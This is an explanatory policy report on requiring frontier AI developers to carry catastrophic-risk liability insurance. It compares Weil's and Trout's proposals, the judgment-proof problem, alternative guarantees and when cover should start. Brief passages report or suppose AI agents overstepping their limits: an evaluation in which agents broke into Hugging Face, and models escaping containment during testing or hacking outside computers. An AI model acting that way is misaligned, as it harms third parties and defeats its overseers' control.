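# Mandatory catastrophic-risk insurance for frontier AI developers

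## How liability insurance works and what the proposal would require

The proposal would require frontier AI developers to hold liability insurance, or an accepted substitute, before a specified activity such as a large training run or the release of a model. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Liability insurance pays the people whom the policyholder harms, and it is already compulsory for some other risky activities. Massachusetts required drivers to buy it in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire later did the same. Tankers without it can dock at almost none of the major oil terminals, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

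Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, proposed an insurance requirement for AI in January 2024, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Cristian Trout proposed a different design that September, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Trout has done much of the detailed work since then. He has something to gain from a requirement, because he now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that specialises in insuring AI risks. No law requiring frontier developers to hold such insurance was found to be in force in December 2026. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, which covers only the United States, lists requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections, but not for insurance.

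### Negligence and strict liability

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so its payouts depend on liability law. In English-speaking countries, a person who suffers harm outside any contract sues in tort, the branch of law that covers car crashes, defective products and medical malpractice. Most such cases are negligence claims, in which the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks victims of an AI system could rarely prove this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, he points out that they would have to name a specific reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and that under current US law not building the system does not count as one.

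Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and a stranger's dynamite. If the tiger injures your hand, its owner owes you compensation even if the cage was a good one. US courts reserve the rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law excerpted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, these are uncommon activities that carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

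Shavell (2024) criticizes the requirement that an activity be uncommon, arguing that it exempts hunting, construction and the piping of natural gas from strict liability, however dangerous they are. He adds that the first Restatement's drafters appear to have invented the requirement. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, while a great many firms and people use them, so a court might apply strict liability to training but not to use.

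Tort scholars disagree about whether strict liability suits AI. The usual argument for it is that if nobody can show why a system acted as it did, nobody can prove negligence, so the company that sells the system should pay and spread the cost through its insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that this leaves out the rule's effect on the cost of insuring against injury, which could rise enough to hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports legal experts saying that few precedents so far settle how careful a developer has to be, or whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent does damage.

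### What a liability policy promises

A liability insurer collects a yearly payment, called the premium, and in return pays damages that the policyholder comes to owe, up to a maximum called the limit. The rate is the yearly premium as a percentage of the limit, which allows comparison between policies of different sizes. The policyholder pays the first part of each claim, called the deductible, and the policy lists exclusions, which are kinds of loss it does not cover. Insurers pass on part of their risk by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance.

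A small firm that blasts rock for road builders might pay $20,000 for a year of liability insurance with a $1 million limit, or 2% of the limit. The policy has a deductible of $10,000 per claim and excludes pollution. The insurer pays $6,000 of the premium to a reinsurer, which agrees to cover whatever the insurer owes above $300,000 on any one claim.

| Month | Damage to others | The firm owes | The insurer pays | Reason |
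|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Broken windows, $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 | Below the deductible |
| June | Cracked houses, $250,000 | $10,000 | $240,000 | Ordinary claim |
| September | Fuel in a stream, $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | Excluded |
| November | Collapsed shop, $1,400,000 | $640,000 | $760,000 | Only $760,000 of the limit is left |

The reinsurer refunds $460,000 of the November payment, which leaves the insurer $540,000 out of pocket for the year. The insurer kept $14,000 of premium from this customer, so it relies on premiums from customers who make no claim to cover the rest. It needs about 39 policies like this one, 38 of them without a claim, to break even before paying salaries.

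Suppose that by November the blasting firm has only $200,000 left. It hands that over and closes, and the owners of the shop receive $960,000 of the $1.4 million due to them. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The part it cannot pay does nothing to deter it. Supporters of an insurance requirement think a frontier developer would be in the same position in a large enough disaster.

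Exclusions are an especially important part of liability policies for AI. Verisk, which provides standard policy forms to much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year.

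### Whose losses the policy pays for

Most of those exclusions concern the ordinary policies of businesses that use AI, which are separate from developers' liability policies. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital shuts for a week. The hospital may have insurance for its own losses, which pays to restore the systems and replace the lost income whoever was at fault. The hospital's insurer can then usually try to recover the money from the developer. The developer's liability insurer pays the hospital only if the developer is legally responsible. An insurance requirement applies only to the developer's policy and does not give hospitals, shops or households any cover of their own.

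An insurance requirement is therefore only as effective as the liability behind it. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticizing California advisers who praised insurance but hardly mentioned liability. If a statute shields developers, or victims cannot prove negligence, the insurer expects to pay little and charges a low premium that no longer reflects the danger. Compulsory insurance would then give developers almost no incentive to reduce it.

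### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

Insurers and people who work on AI policy often mean different things by "catastrophe." One insurer's glossary, *Insurance Terms*, defines a catastrophe loss as a large loss that is very hard to forecast, and gives no minimum dollar amount. As a working threshold, a liability claim can be considered catastrophic in insurers' sense if it reaches hundreds of millions of dollars from a single event.

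In AI policy, "catastrophic" usually implies mass casualties. The model bill in Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure or $1 billion in property damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic that would let a federal judge halt a model over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Weil uses "catastrophic" for everything up to human extinction.

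The two usages of "catastrophic" overlap for smaller disasters but differ for the largest ones. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so 100 deaths amount to a loss of about $1 billion, which an insurer would call a catastrophe (courts tend to award somewhat less). Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no private insurer could cover. From here on, a catastrophic loss means a single event that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a societal-scale loss means one too large for private insurers to cover, such as a pandemic or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

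### What a lawmaker has to choose

An insurance mandate leaves at least five questions open, starting with who must buy the insurance. The Future of Life Institute bill, which imposes strict liability but doesn't require insurance, selects developers partly by whether their model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Anthropic's framework adds a financial test, covering companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A test based only on computing power would cover a thinly funded company with one enormous model, which is the company least able to pay for an accident. The financial test could exempt it. A mandate must also settle whether to cover companies that adapt or sell a model another firm built. Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that, under his preferred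 rule, a victim could potentially sue all of these companies, including the original developer. According to Conventus Law, Vietnam's AI law requires the business that deployed a high-risk system to compensate the victim first if the system causes damage despite being properly managed.

A statute could require insurance for all of a developer's liability to third parties, or only for liability from a defined class of disaster. The narrower requirement needs a definition precise enough for an insurer and a court to tell whether an event qualifies when it happens.

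The amount of coverage to require is probably the hardest choice. A legislature can write one minimum into law, as with car insurance, or a minimum that rises with the danger of the model. Weil told Filan in 2024 that, as he understood it, insurance policies topped out around $10 billion, although his paper had assumed that companies could insure against as much as $1 trillion. He would start from a low figure and let developers prove it wrong, for example by buying a $100 billion policy, which would show that risks up to that size are insurable. Current coverage is far smaller. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, according to CSIS, and Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million on its policy for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times.

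Lawmakers must also specify whose promise to pay would satisfy the requirement. The seller might be a commercial insurer or a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the frontier companies form a mutual. Dattani co-founded AIUC, so he has the same conflict of interest as Trout. A law might also accept a bond or a captive, which is an insurer owned by the firm it insures.

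The last question is when developers must have insurance. If they need it only before releasing a model, harm during training or testing could go uninsured. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. If developers need insurance before training, insurers must guess what the finished model will be able to do. Weil now favours yearly policies that cover the developer as a whole, with a fresh assessment whenever something large changes, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

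### Weil's proposal and Trout's

Weil proposes mandatory insurance to support strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI. He also wants a new use of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have gone far worse, the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. In the example he gave Filan, a system carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a million people and a 1 in a million risk of human extinction. That is 100 expected deaths from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second, and courts would spread damages for these expected deaths across the smaller cases that reach trial. Weil adds insurance because this liability will not deter some developers, who either underestimate the danger or expect few such near misses. Legislatures would therefore require coverage that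 scales with dangerous capabilities, based on those a developer anticipates before training and those it has measured before deployment. The developer could proceed only after persuading an insurer to sell it a policy it can afford. His summary does not specify how many dollars of coverage a given capability would require. A February 2026 talk listed by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also combines strict liability, punitive damages and mandatory insurance.

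Trout's 2024 proposal borrows from nuclear power. He wrote it as an independent researcher with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative; his later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), lists an AIUC address and states that AIUC did not fund the research. His scheme covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for them, with most defences removed. Liability would also be exclusive to the developer, so that one accident could not draw on several companies' policies, and it would be capped. Trout accepts that a cap seems to encourage carelessness, but argues that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so a cap well above the developer's own means, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. He thinks a cap much above, say, $200 billion would reduce activity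 without making anyone more careful, but offers no data for this. He gives two further reasons for making insurance compulsory. The company that pushes furthest ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk, and a premium due today is harder to ignore than a disaster that may never come. Insurers also need not worry that only the most dangerous developers will buy cover.

The two differ most over the cap. Suppose a disaster costs $300 billion and the cap is $200 billion. Under Trout's rule the developer would owe $200 billion, and he looks to government schemes for the other $100 billion. Under Weil's rule the developer would owe all $300 billion, but the victims could collect only the total of its assets and its insurance, which might well be less than $200 billion. The gap is wider still after a near miss. Trout would hold the developer strictly liable for the harm actually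 done, while Weil would have a jury charge it for the catastrophe that did not happen.

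## Developers who cannot pay for the harm they cause

The standard economic argument for requiring dangerous businesses to carry insurance is that companies are too careless when they could cause more harm than they could pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) put this argument into a mathematical model. It applies even to rich companies if the harm they could cause is large enough.

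In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one, since either would take everything he has. People in this position take too few precautions and take up risky activities they should leave alone. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. Such people also have little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would go towards damages he would never have paid himself.

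Applied to frontier AI, the argument for an insurance requirement needs four claims:

1. A company that cannot pay for a disaster spends too little on preventing it.
2. An insurer's premium can supply the missing incentive.
3. Frontier developers are in this position.
4. Developers will not buy enough insurance unless the law makes them.

### Why a company would skip a worthwhile precaution

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, for which it would be strictly liable. A precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. This would cut society's expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million a year to $50 million, and it will not spend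 $200 million to save $50 million.

One objection is that when a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets, as the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric pointed out in a 2017 paper that Trout discusses in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If investors think the developer in the example is worth $100 billion, halving a 1% chance of losing it is worth $500 million a year to them, and they would want the precaution even without insurance. The objection is strong for AI companies, whose value lies mostly in the future. But Evans and Gilpatric found that the wish to survive can make a company either more or less careful. A company that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than it should. One that mainly fears running out of money takes less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. Trout thinks many AI start-ups fit the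 second description, because they worry more about falling behind a rival than about a rare disaster.

A developer's incentive to take care also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it gains more from taking care than it would under strict liability. In the example, a developer would buy the precaution under negligence once it had $20 billion to lose, but under strict liability only once it had $40 billion. Shavell proved the general result that judgment-proof companies are less likely to take too little care under negligence. This weighs against strict liability, which Weil and Trout both favor. But negligence has this advantage only if victims can prove that the developer was negligent, and Weil thinks they rarely could.

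There is also a technical reply, but it matters little here. Victims would take a judgment-proof company's remaining money in a bankruptcy, so each dollar it spends on safety effectively costs it slightly less than a dollar. Because this accident is so unlikely, the discount on the $200 million precaution is only about $1 million.

The judgment-proof argument is about harm to people outside the company, and mostly about rare and very large harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that insurance requirements tend to do more harm than good when the victims are the company's own customers, because customers who know the danger will pay less for the product. For example, a chatbot that invents company policies loses business, so its maker has a commercial reason to fix it. But if a model escapes during testing and attacks strangers' computers,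 the victims can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy.

Trout cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that companies with little to lose are less careful, and Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance helps. Drilling insurers had decades of spills and accidents to learn from, but insurers have nothing comparable for frontier AI.

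### How a premium could restore the incentive

Now suppose the law requires the same developer to carry $50 billion of cover, and that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out. Without the precaution, the premium is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year. With the precaution, it is $250 million. The developer saves $250 million on its premium for an outlay of $200 million, and the precaution pays. (The developer's own assets are still at risk too, because $100 billion of harm would exhaust the policy and bankrupt it. Counting those, it saves nearly $300 million.)

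The precaution becomes worthwhile for the developer at about $30 billion of cover. Trout estimates that private insurers could sell one company at most about $20 billion. With that much cover, the precaution would save the developer only about $150 million, and the developer would still skip it.

The effect of insurance also depends on whether the insurer can tell that the developer has taken the precaution. If it cannot, it charges $500 million either way, and the developer has slightly less reason to take the precaution than it would without insurance. Having paid the premium, the developer has $9.5 billion left to lose instead of $10 billion, so halving the risk is worth $47.5 million to it instead of $50 million. A cheaper precaution costing $49 million would be worth buying without insurance but not with it.

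| Who weighs the precaution | Yearly saving | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 million | Yes |
| Developer without insurance | $50 million | No |
| Developer with $50 billion of cover, insurer sees the precaution | About $300 million | Yes |
| Developer with $20 billion of cover, insurer sees the precaution | About $150 million | No |
| Developer with $50 billion of cover, insurer cannot see it | About $48 million | No |

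Shavell's two papers show that the pattern is general. In the 1986 model, companies required to buy full cover take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot observe it, companies take no care, because the policy pays for all the harm and the premium never changes. He returns to the electric utility, now with $200 million in assets and a legal duty to buy $1 billion of cover. It might skimp on inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk. He expects insurers to be better at checking equipment than conduct. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a developer has installed access controls, but would find it harder to know whether managers listen when a safety tester asks them to delay a release.

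Insurance does some good even if the insurer cannot see whether a developer takes precautions, because the premium charges the developer for the activity itself. Suppose the model in the example would earn $600 million a year. With the precaution, it would cost society $700 million a year: $200 million for the precaution and $500 million in expected harm. An uninsured developer would still build it, because its own expected loss is only $100 million. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion, an insurer that could not see the precaution would charge it $1 billion a year, more than the model would earn, so the developer would not build it.

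A developer collects only part of the benefit its models create, so a premium that reflects all of the harm could stop projects that are worth having. In 2024, Trout gave this as one reason to cap liability, which would keep premiums affordable.

A law could instead require the developer to hold a minimum amount of its own money. Shavell (2005) found that if insurers can observe how careful companies are, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. Insurers can then charge safer companies less, while an asset requirement does not make qualifying companies more careful. If insurers cannot observe care, either rule may be better, since an asset requirement leaves companies' own money at stake. Both rules can shut out people who would do more good than harm but cannot afford to comply. Shavell thinks this matters less for firms, which can borrow against expected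 profits.

Shavell's 2005 model assumes that care makes an accident less likely. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh adapted the model to care that makes an accident less severe, and found that it could be best to bar judgment-proof people from the activity. AI developers can take both kinds of care. Testing before release lowers the chance of a disaster, and a monitoring system that shuts down a misbehaving agent limits the damage. The theory therefore gives no general answer on which rule suits AI developers, and the case for insurance depends heavily on how much an insurer can find out about a developer's care.

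### Which developers could pay $20 billion

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Trout asked whether the leading developers could pay an unexpected court judgment of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most he thinks private insurance could cover. Using mid-2025 figures, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Mistral, a French developer with annualized revenue of about $30 million, and Cohere, a Canadian developer with about $100 million, could not. Much of what such companies own is software and know-how, which is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and their staff can leave.

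Trout was less sure about the companies in between. Anthropic and OpenAI might raise the money from investors, or the investors might panic and pull out. He thought Elon Musk's company xAI was safer than its low revenue suggested, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. But shareholders are not normally liable for their company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to spend it on them.

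Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since outgrown these figures. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, at about $2 billion. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) puts it at nearly $70 billion a year, but that figure comes from unnamed sources and deserves some caution. OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026). If it succeeds, that round alone would cover the judgment in Trout's test.

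A developer with high revenue may still have little money available for victims, however. In 2024 OpenAI lost around $5 billion, more than its revenue for the year. Victims would compete with other creditors for the company's cash and the proceeds of whatever it could sell. The company would also need new investors just after causing a catastrophe, perhaps with its main product switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably now find $20 billion in an ordinary month, but it is much less certain that they could do so in the month after a disaster.

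Even a company with $500 billion in net assets is judgment-proof if it causes $1 trillion of harm. Insurance would hardly help, because $20 billion of cover would raise the amount it has at stake by only 4%. The same policy would triple the amount at stake for a developer with $10 billion. So an insurance requirement that the market could meet would do most for small developers and very little for the richest. Trout says this surprised him, since he and Weil had both treated insolvency as the main problem in their earlier work.

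If insurance pays the first $20 billion of a claim against a company that could have paid it anyway, the company has less to lose than it would without insurance. Weil would avoid this by having insurance pay only after the developer's own assets run out. In the usual form of the rule that Shavell studied, a company's assets count towards the requirement, so a rich company need not buy insurance. That leaves a loophole, because a rich parent company could put its AI work into a thinly funded subsidiary. One remedy, which Shavell suggested in 1986, is to hold the parent liable as well.

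### Why developers would not insure voluntarily

A judgment-proof company gains almost nothing from the insurance that society wants it to have. In the worked example, $50 billion of cover would cost the developer at least $250 million a year, and a $100 billion disaster would still bankrupt it. If the developer did not take the precaution, full cover would cost $1 billion a year and protect it from an expected loss of $100 million. Shavell shows that a company indifferent to risk never buys such a policy, and that a company that dislikes risk buys one only if its assets are above a certain level.

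Developers do buy some insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage, and business customers often require their suppliers to carry liability policies. Those policies cover ordinary claims, but according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays on any one claim. Customers therefore do little to make developers insure against the disasters that mandatory insurance is meant to cover.

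Supporters of compulsion have three further arguments, and unlike insolvency, these could apply to a company with hundreds of billions of dollars.

Competition discourages developers from insuring voluntarily. A developer that insured alone would carry a cost that its rivals did not, and it might have to accept its insurer's conditions on testing and release. The premium would be affordable, since $250 million a year is about 5% of the more than $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, but a few weeks' delay caused by those conditions might cost far more. Rivals would also get part of the benefit, because a disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation. A requirement removes this disadvantage only among the companies it covers, and a national law might not cover a competitor abroad.

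Developers' optimism is another reason to make insurance compulsory. Trout compares the over-optimistic front-runner to a victim of the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. A developer that can pay for the harm can still be too optimistic. Suppose a developer with $500 billion faces the same 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, but believes the chance is 0.1%. It thinks the $200 million precaution would save it $50 million a year, when the true figure is $500 million. If it had to carry $50 billion of cover, an insurer with an accurate estimate would offer $250 million off the premium for taking the precaution, and the developer would take it whatever it believed about the risk. With $20 billion of cover, the discount would be only $100 million, which is too small to change the developer's decision.

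This assumes that the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's, but insurers can suffer from the winner's curse too, because a developer shopping for cover will tend to choose the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk. Trout replies that insurers learned long ago to charge extra for uncertain risks, and that regulators check whether insurers could survive rare disasters. That is a reason to trust insurers more than a start-up about rare losses in general, but it does not show that they know more than the developer about its own model.

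The remaining argument for a mandate is that the riskier developers would be the ones to buy insurance voluntarily. If one developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of a disaster, another has a 1.5% chance, and an insurer cannot tell them apart, it charges both the average rate of 1%, or $500 million for $50 billion of cover. That is twice what the safer developer's risk justifies, so it drops out, and the insurer has to raise the price to $750 million for the one that remains. Economists call this adverse selection. A mandate keeps both developers insured, but the safer one then subsidizes the other, and neither has a reason to become safer until the insurer can tell them apart.

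But this is hard to reconcile with the argument from optimism. If the most reckless developers are also the most confident, they will refuse to insure, and those that buy voluntarily will be the safer ones. Trout made both arguments in 2024. By 2025 he was citing studies in which cautious consumers bought insurance and overconfident ones did not, and he warned that a mandate may then just move money from the cautious to the overconfident. It is unknown whether companies behave this way. With so few frontier developers, the answer may depend on their executives' temperament.

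Trout now thinks that competition, optimism and the cost of safety research distort developers' choices at least as much as insolvency does. His case rests partly on intuition. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He also cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that safety gets too little attention, but it does not show that insurance would fix the problem.

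A fairly priced premium alone would not change the trade-off between safety and speed that racing developers face, as Trout concedes. So the case for making the richest developers buy insurance depends on insurers also inspecting them, setting conditions, paying for safety research or refusing to sell. Because Trout works at AIUC, evidence that insurers would do so should come from other people.

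## Ways a developer could prove it can pay

A law that requires frontier developers to show they can pay for a disaster has to state which kinds of proof it accepts. Besides insurance, US regulators of mines, hazardous-waste sites and rocket launches accept money held in trust, guarantees from banks or sureties and, in some cases, a company's own financial statements. All of these can get victims paid, but most give no outsider a reason to check how safely the company operates.

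Suppose the required sum is $2 billion, roughly the minimum Trout would require of frontier developers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*.

### Six kinds of guarantee

If the developer buys a policy from an outside insurer, the insurer pays up to $2 billion of what the developer owes and shares the loss with its reinsurers. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the developer's security and testing before it sells the policy and while the policy runs. For this cover, the developer pays only the premium. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a policy of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of its limit a year. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. He doubts that insurers would sell much more than $500 million of cover without government intervention, so the price of a $2 billion policy is hypothetical for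 now.

For victims, a surety bond works much like insurance. The surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay them if the developer does not, but it can then demand the whole sum back from the developer. The surety loses money only if the developer can't repay it, so it mostly examines the developer's finances. It also charges less than an insurer would, because it expects to recover what it pays. For illustration, a 1% annual fee on a $2 billion bond would be $20 million.

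A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay on demand. After paying, the bank collects from the developer, as a surety would. The bank may ask for collateral, and the $2 billion counts against what the developer can borrow for other purposes.

The developer could also give $2 billion to a trustee to hold for future victims. If lawyers draw up the trust properly, the developer's other creditors cannot take the money in a bankruptcy. But the trust ties up a lot of cash. If the developer pays 10% a year to raise capital and the trust earns 4% on safe bonds, the arrangement costs $120 million a year, as much as the cheaper insurance policy.

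Under a balance-sheet test, the developer shows the regulator that it has enough net assets or a good enough credit rating, and promises to pay without setting any money aside. This costs almost nothing, but it works only if the developer still has the money after the disaster.

The developer could also pay a premium to its own captive insurer, which would issue the $2 billion policy. Trout notes that major corporations commonly have a captive, because it saves an outside insurer's markup and lets them share less information. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the captive owns. A captive with $2 billion in government bonds gives much the same assurance as a trust fund, while one that has lent its reserves back to its parent gives much the same assurance as a balance-sheet test. A captive can also put outsiders' money at risk by buying reinsurance or issuing a catastrophe bond,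 whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs.

| Guarantee for $2 billion | Who loses money after a disaster | Who inspects the developer | Cash tied up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside insurer's policy | The insurer and its reinsurers | The insurer, on safety and finances | None beyond the premium |
| Surety bond | The developer, or the surety if the developer is bankrupt | The surety, mostly on finances | A fee and any collateral |
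| Letter of credit | The developer, or the bank if the developer is bankrupt | The bank, mostly on finances | A fee, any collateral and some borrowing power |
| Trust fund | The developer | Nobody | $2 billion |
| Balance-sheet test | The developer, or the victims if its money has gone | The regulator, on accounts only | None |
| Captive | The developer, or the victims if the captive is short of money | Nobody, unless reinsurers take part of the risk | Whatever the developer puts in, up to $2 billion |

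Suppose a developer with $50 billion causes $2 billion of harm. If it has a surety bond, it loses $2 billion, the same as with no guarantee, so the bond does not change its incentive to take care. If it has an insurance policy, it loses only the deductible and pays a higher premium the next year. Because the insurer bears most of the loss, the developer has less incentive to take care (moral hazard), and the insurer has to make up for this by inspecting the developer and adjusting the premium. If the developer had only $100 million, a surety would expect to recover little of what it paid out, so it would either refuse to sell a bond or ask for close to $2 billion in collateral.

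### The dispute over captives and balance-sheet tests

If the only aim is to compensate victims, there is a good case for letting rich companies use captives or balance-sheet tests. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets can pay $2 billion itself. If it has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, its expected loss is $20 million a year, but a policy priced at 6% of the coverage would cost $120 million. The developer could spend the difference on safety, and its own money would still be at stake.

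Trout replies that a captive would do little or nothing about the problems he sees at the richest developers, such as overconfidence and the race for market share, because it belongs to the company whose judgment is in doubt. An outside insurer also needs a good financial-strength rating to attract customers, whereas a captive can accept a downgrade if its only customer, the parent company, wants it to take more risk. Trout would therefore bar captives that insure only their parent company, and require insurers to hold a rating of about A or better from the rating agency AM Best.

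Trout's employer would gain from such a rule, but Weil makes a related argument about the private organizations that certify developers' safety. In July 2026 he criticized bills under which developers would choose and pay these organizations, arguing that an auditor who depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to grade leniently. A developer has even more control over its own captive. But a captive, unlike an auditor, pays when it is wrong, even if it pays with its parent's money. The case against captives therefore depends on whether an outsider would judge the risk better than the developer does, and neither Trout nor Weil shows that one would.

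Trout also complains that captives favor the richest firms. If Alphabet and Microsoft can insure themselves, smaller developers have to look for $2 billion of coverage in a market that probably won't sell it. Barring captives would put them all in the same position. Trout hopes they would then form a mutual or, failing that, that regulators would compel insurers to join a pool. But a $120 million premium would hardly matter to Alphabet, while it would be four times Mistral's annualized revenue in mid-2025. Trout answers that if the law covered smaller developers, the required sum could rise and fall with their activity.

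As a compromise, a law could let a developer cover $1.5 billion through a captive and make it buy the other $500 million from outside insurers, which is around the most that Trout thinks they would sell. According to his contacts in the industry, insurers pay disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, so $500 million should be enough to make them inspect. An outside insurer would have far more reason to inspect if it paid the first $500 million of any claim than if it paid only after the captive had spent $1.5 billion.

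### Before training, internal use or release

A law could require the guarantee before a developer trains a model, before its staff use it, or before customers get access.

| Harm | Required before training | Required before internal use | Required before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model attacks outside computers during training | In place | Too late | Too late |
| A thief copies a finished model that staff already use | In place | In place | Too late |
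| An agent breaks into another company during testing | In place | In place if testing counts as use | Too late |
| A customer uses the released model in an attack | In place | In place | In place |

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a guarantee due at release would have come too late. One due before internal use would have helped only if the law counted testing as use. Weil sees weakened safeguards and breached containment both in that incident and in the worst scenarios. If he is right, a requirement that begins at release would not cover some of the most informative accidents.

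An early deadline for proving ability to pay leaves the insurer with less information. Weil would base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer makes the model available. Before training begins, the insurer knows only the planned computing power and the developer's past record. A regulator can also detect a release much more easily than the start of a training run.

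Rocket regulators face a similar problem, because a rocket can explode on the ground as well as in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, calculates separate sums for the two phases, according to its *Financial Responsibility*. An AI law could likewise set one sum for training and a larger one, such as the $2 billion, for everything after it. A company would then not need its full guarantee while training a model that may never work.

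### Yearly policies and harms that surface later

Under the yearly policies that Weil favors, ordinary updates to a model would need no new assessment as long as its abilities stayed within the range the insurer had already evaluated. A new frontier training run or the discovery of unexpected abilities would require one. The premium would change with the developer's activities. Weil compares this to workers' compensation insurance, where an employer pays based on its estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year.

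He does not explain what would happen if a fresh assessment went badly. Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy that starts in January, and in June its new model turns out to be much better at hacking than the insurer expected. If the insurer could cancel at once, the developer would lose its cover just when the danger had grown. The US launch rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, prevent a similar gap in launch insurance by requiring 30 days' notice to the FAA, and its approval, before anyone can cancel or reduce the cover early.

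Those rules also require the full limit to be available for each occurrence. Without a similar rule, a developer whose policy paid $1.5 billion in March would have only $500 million of cover for the rest of the year.

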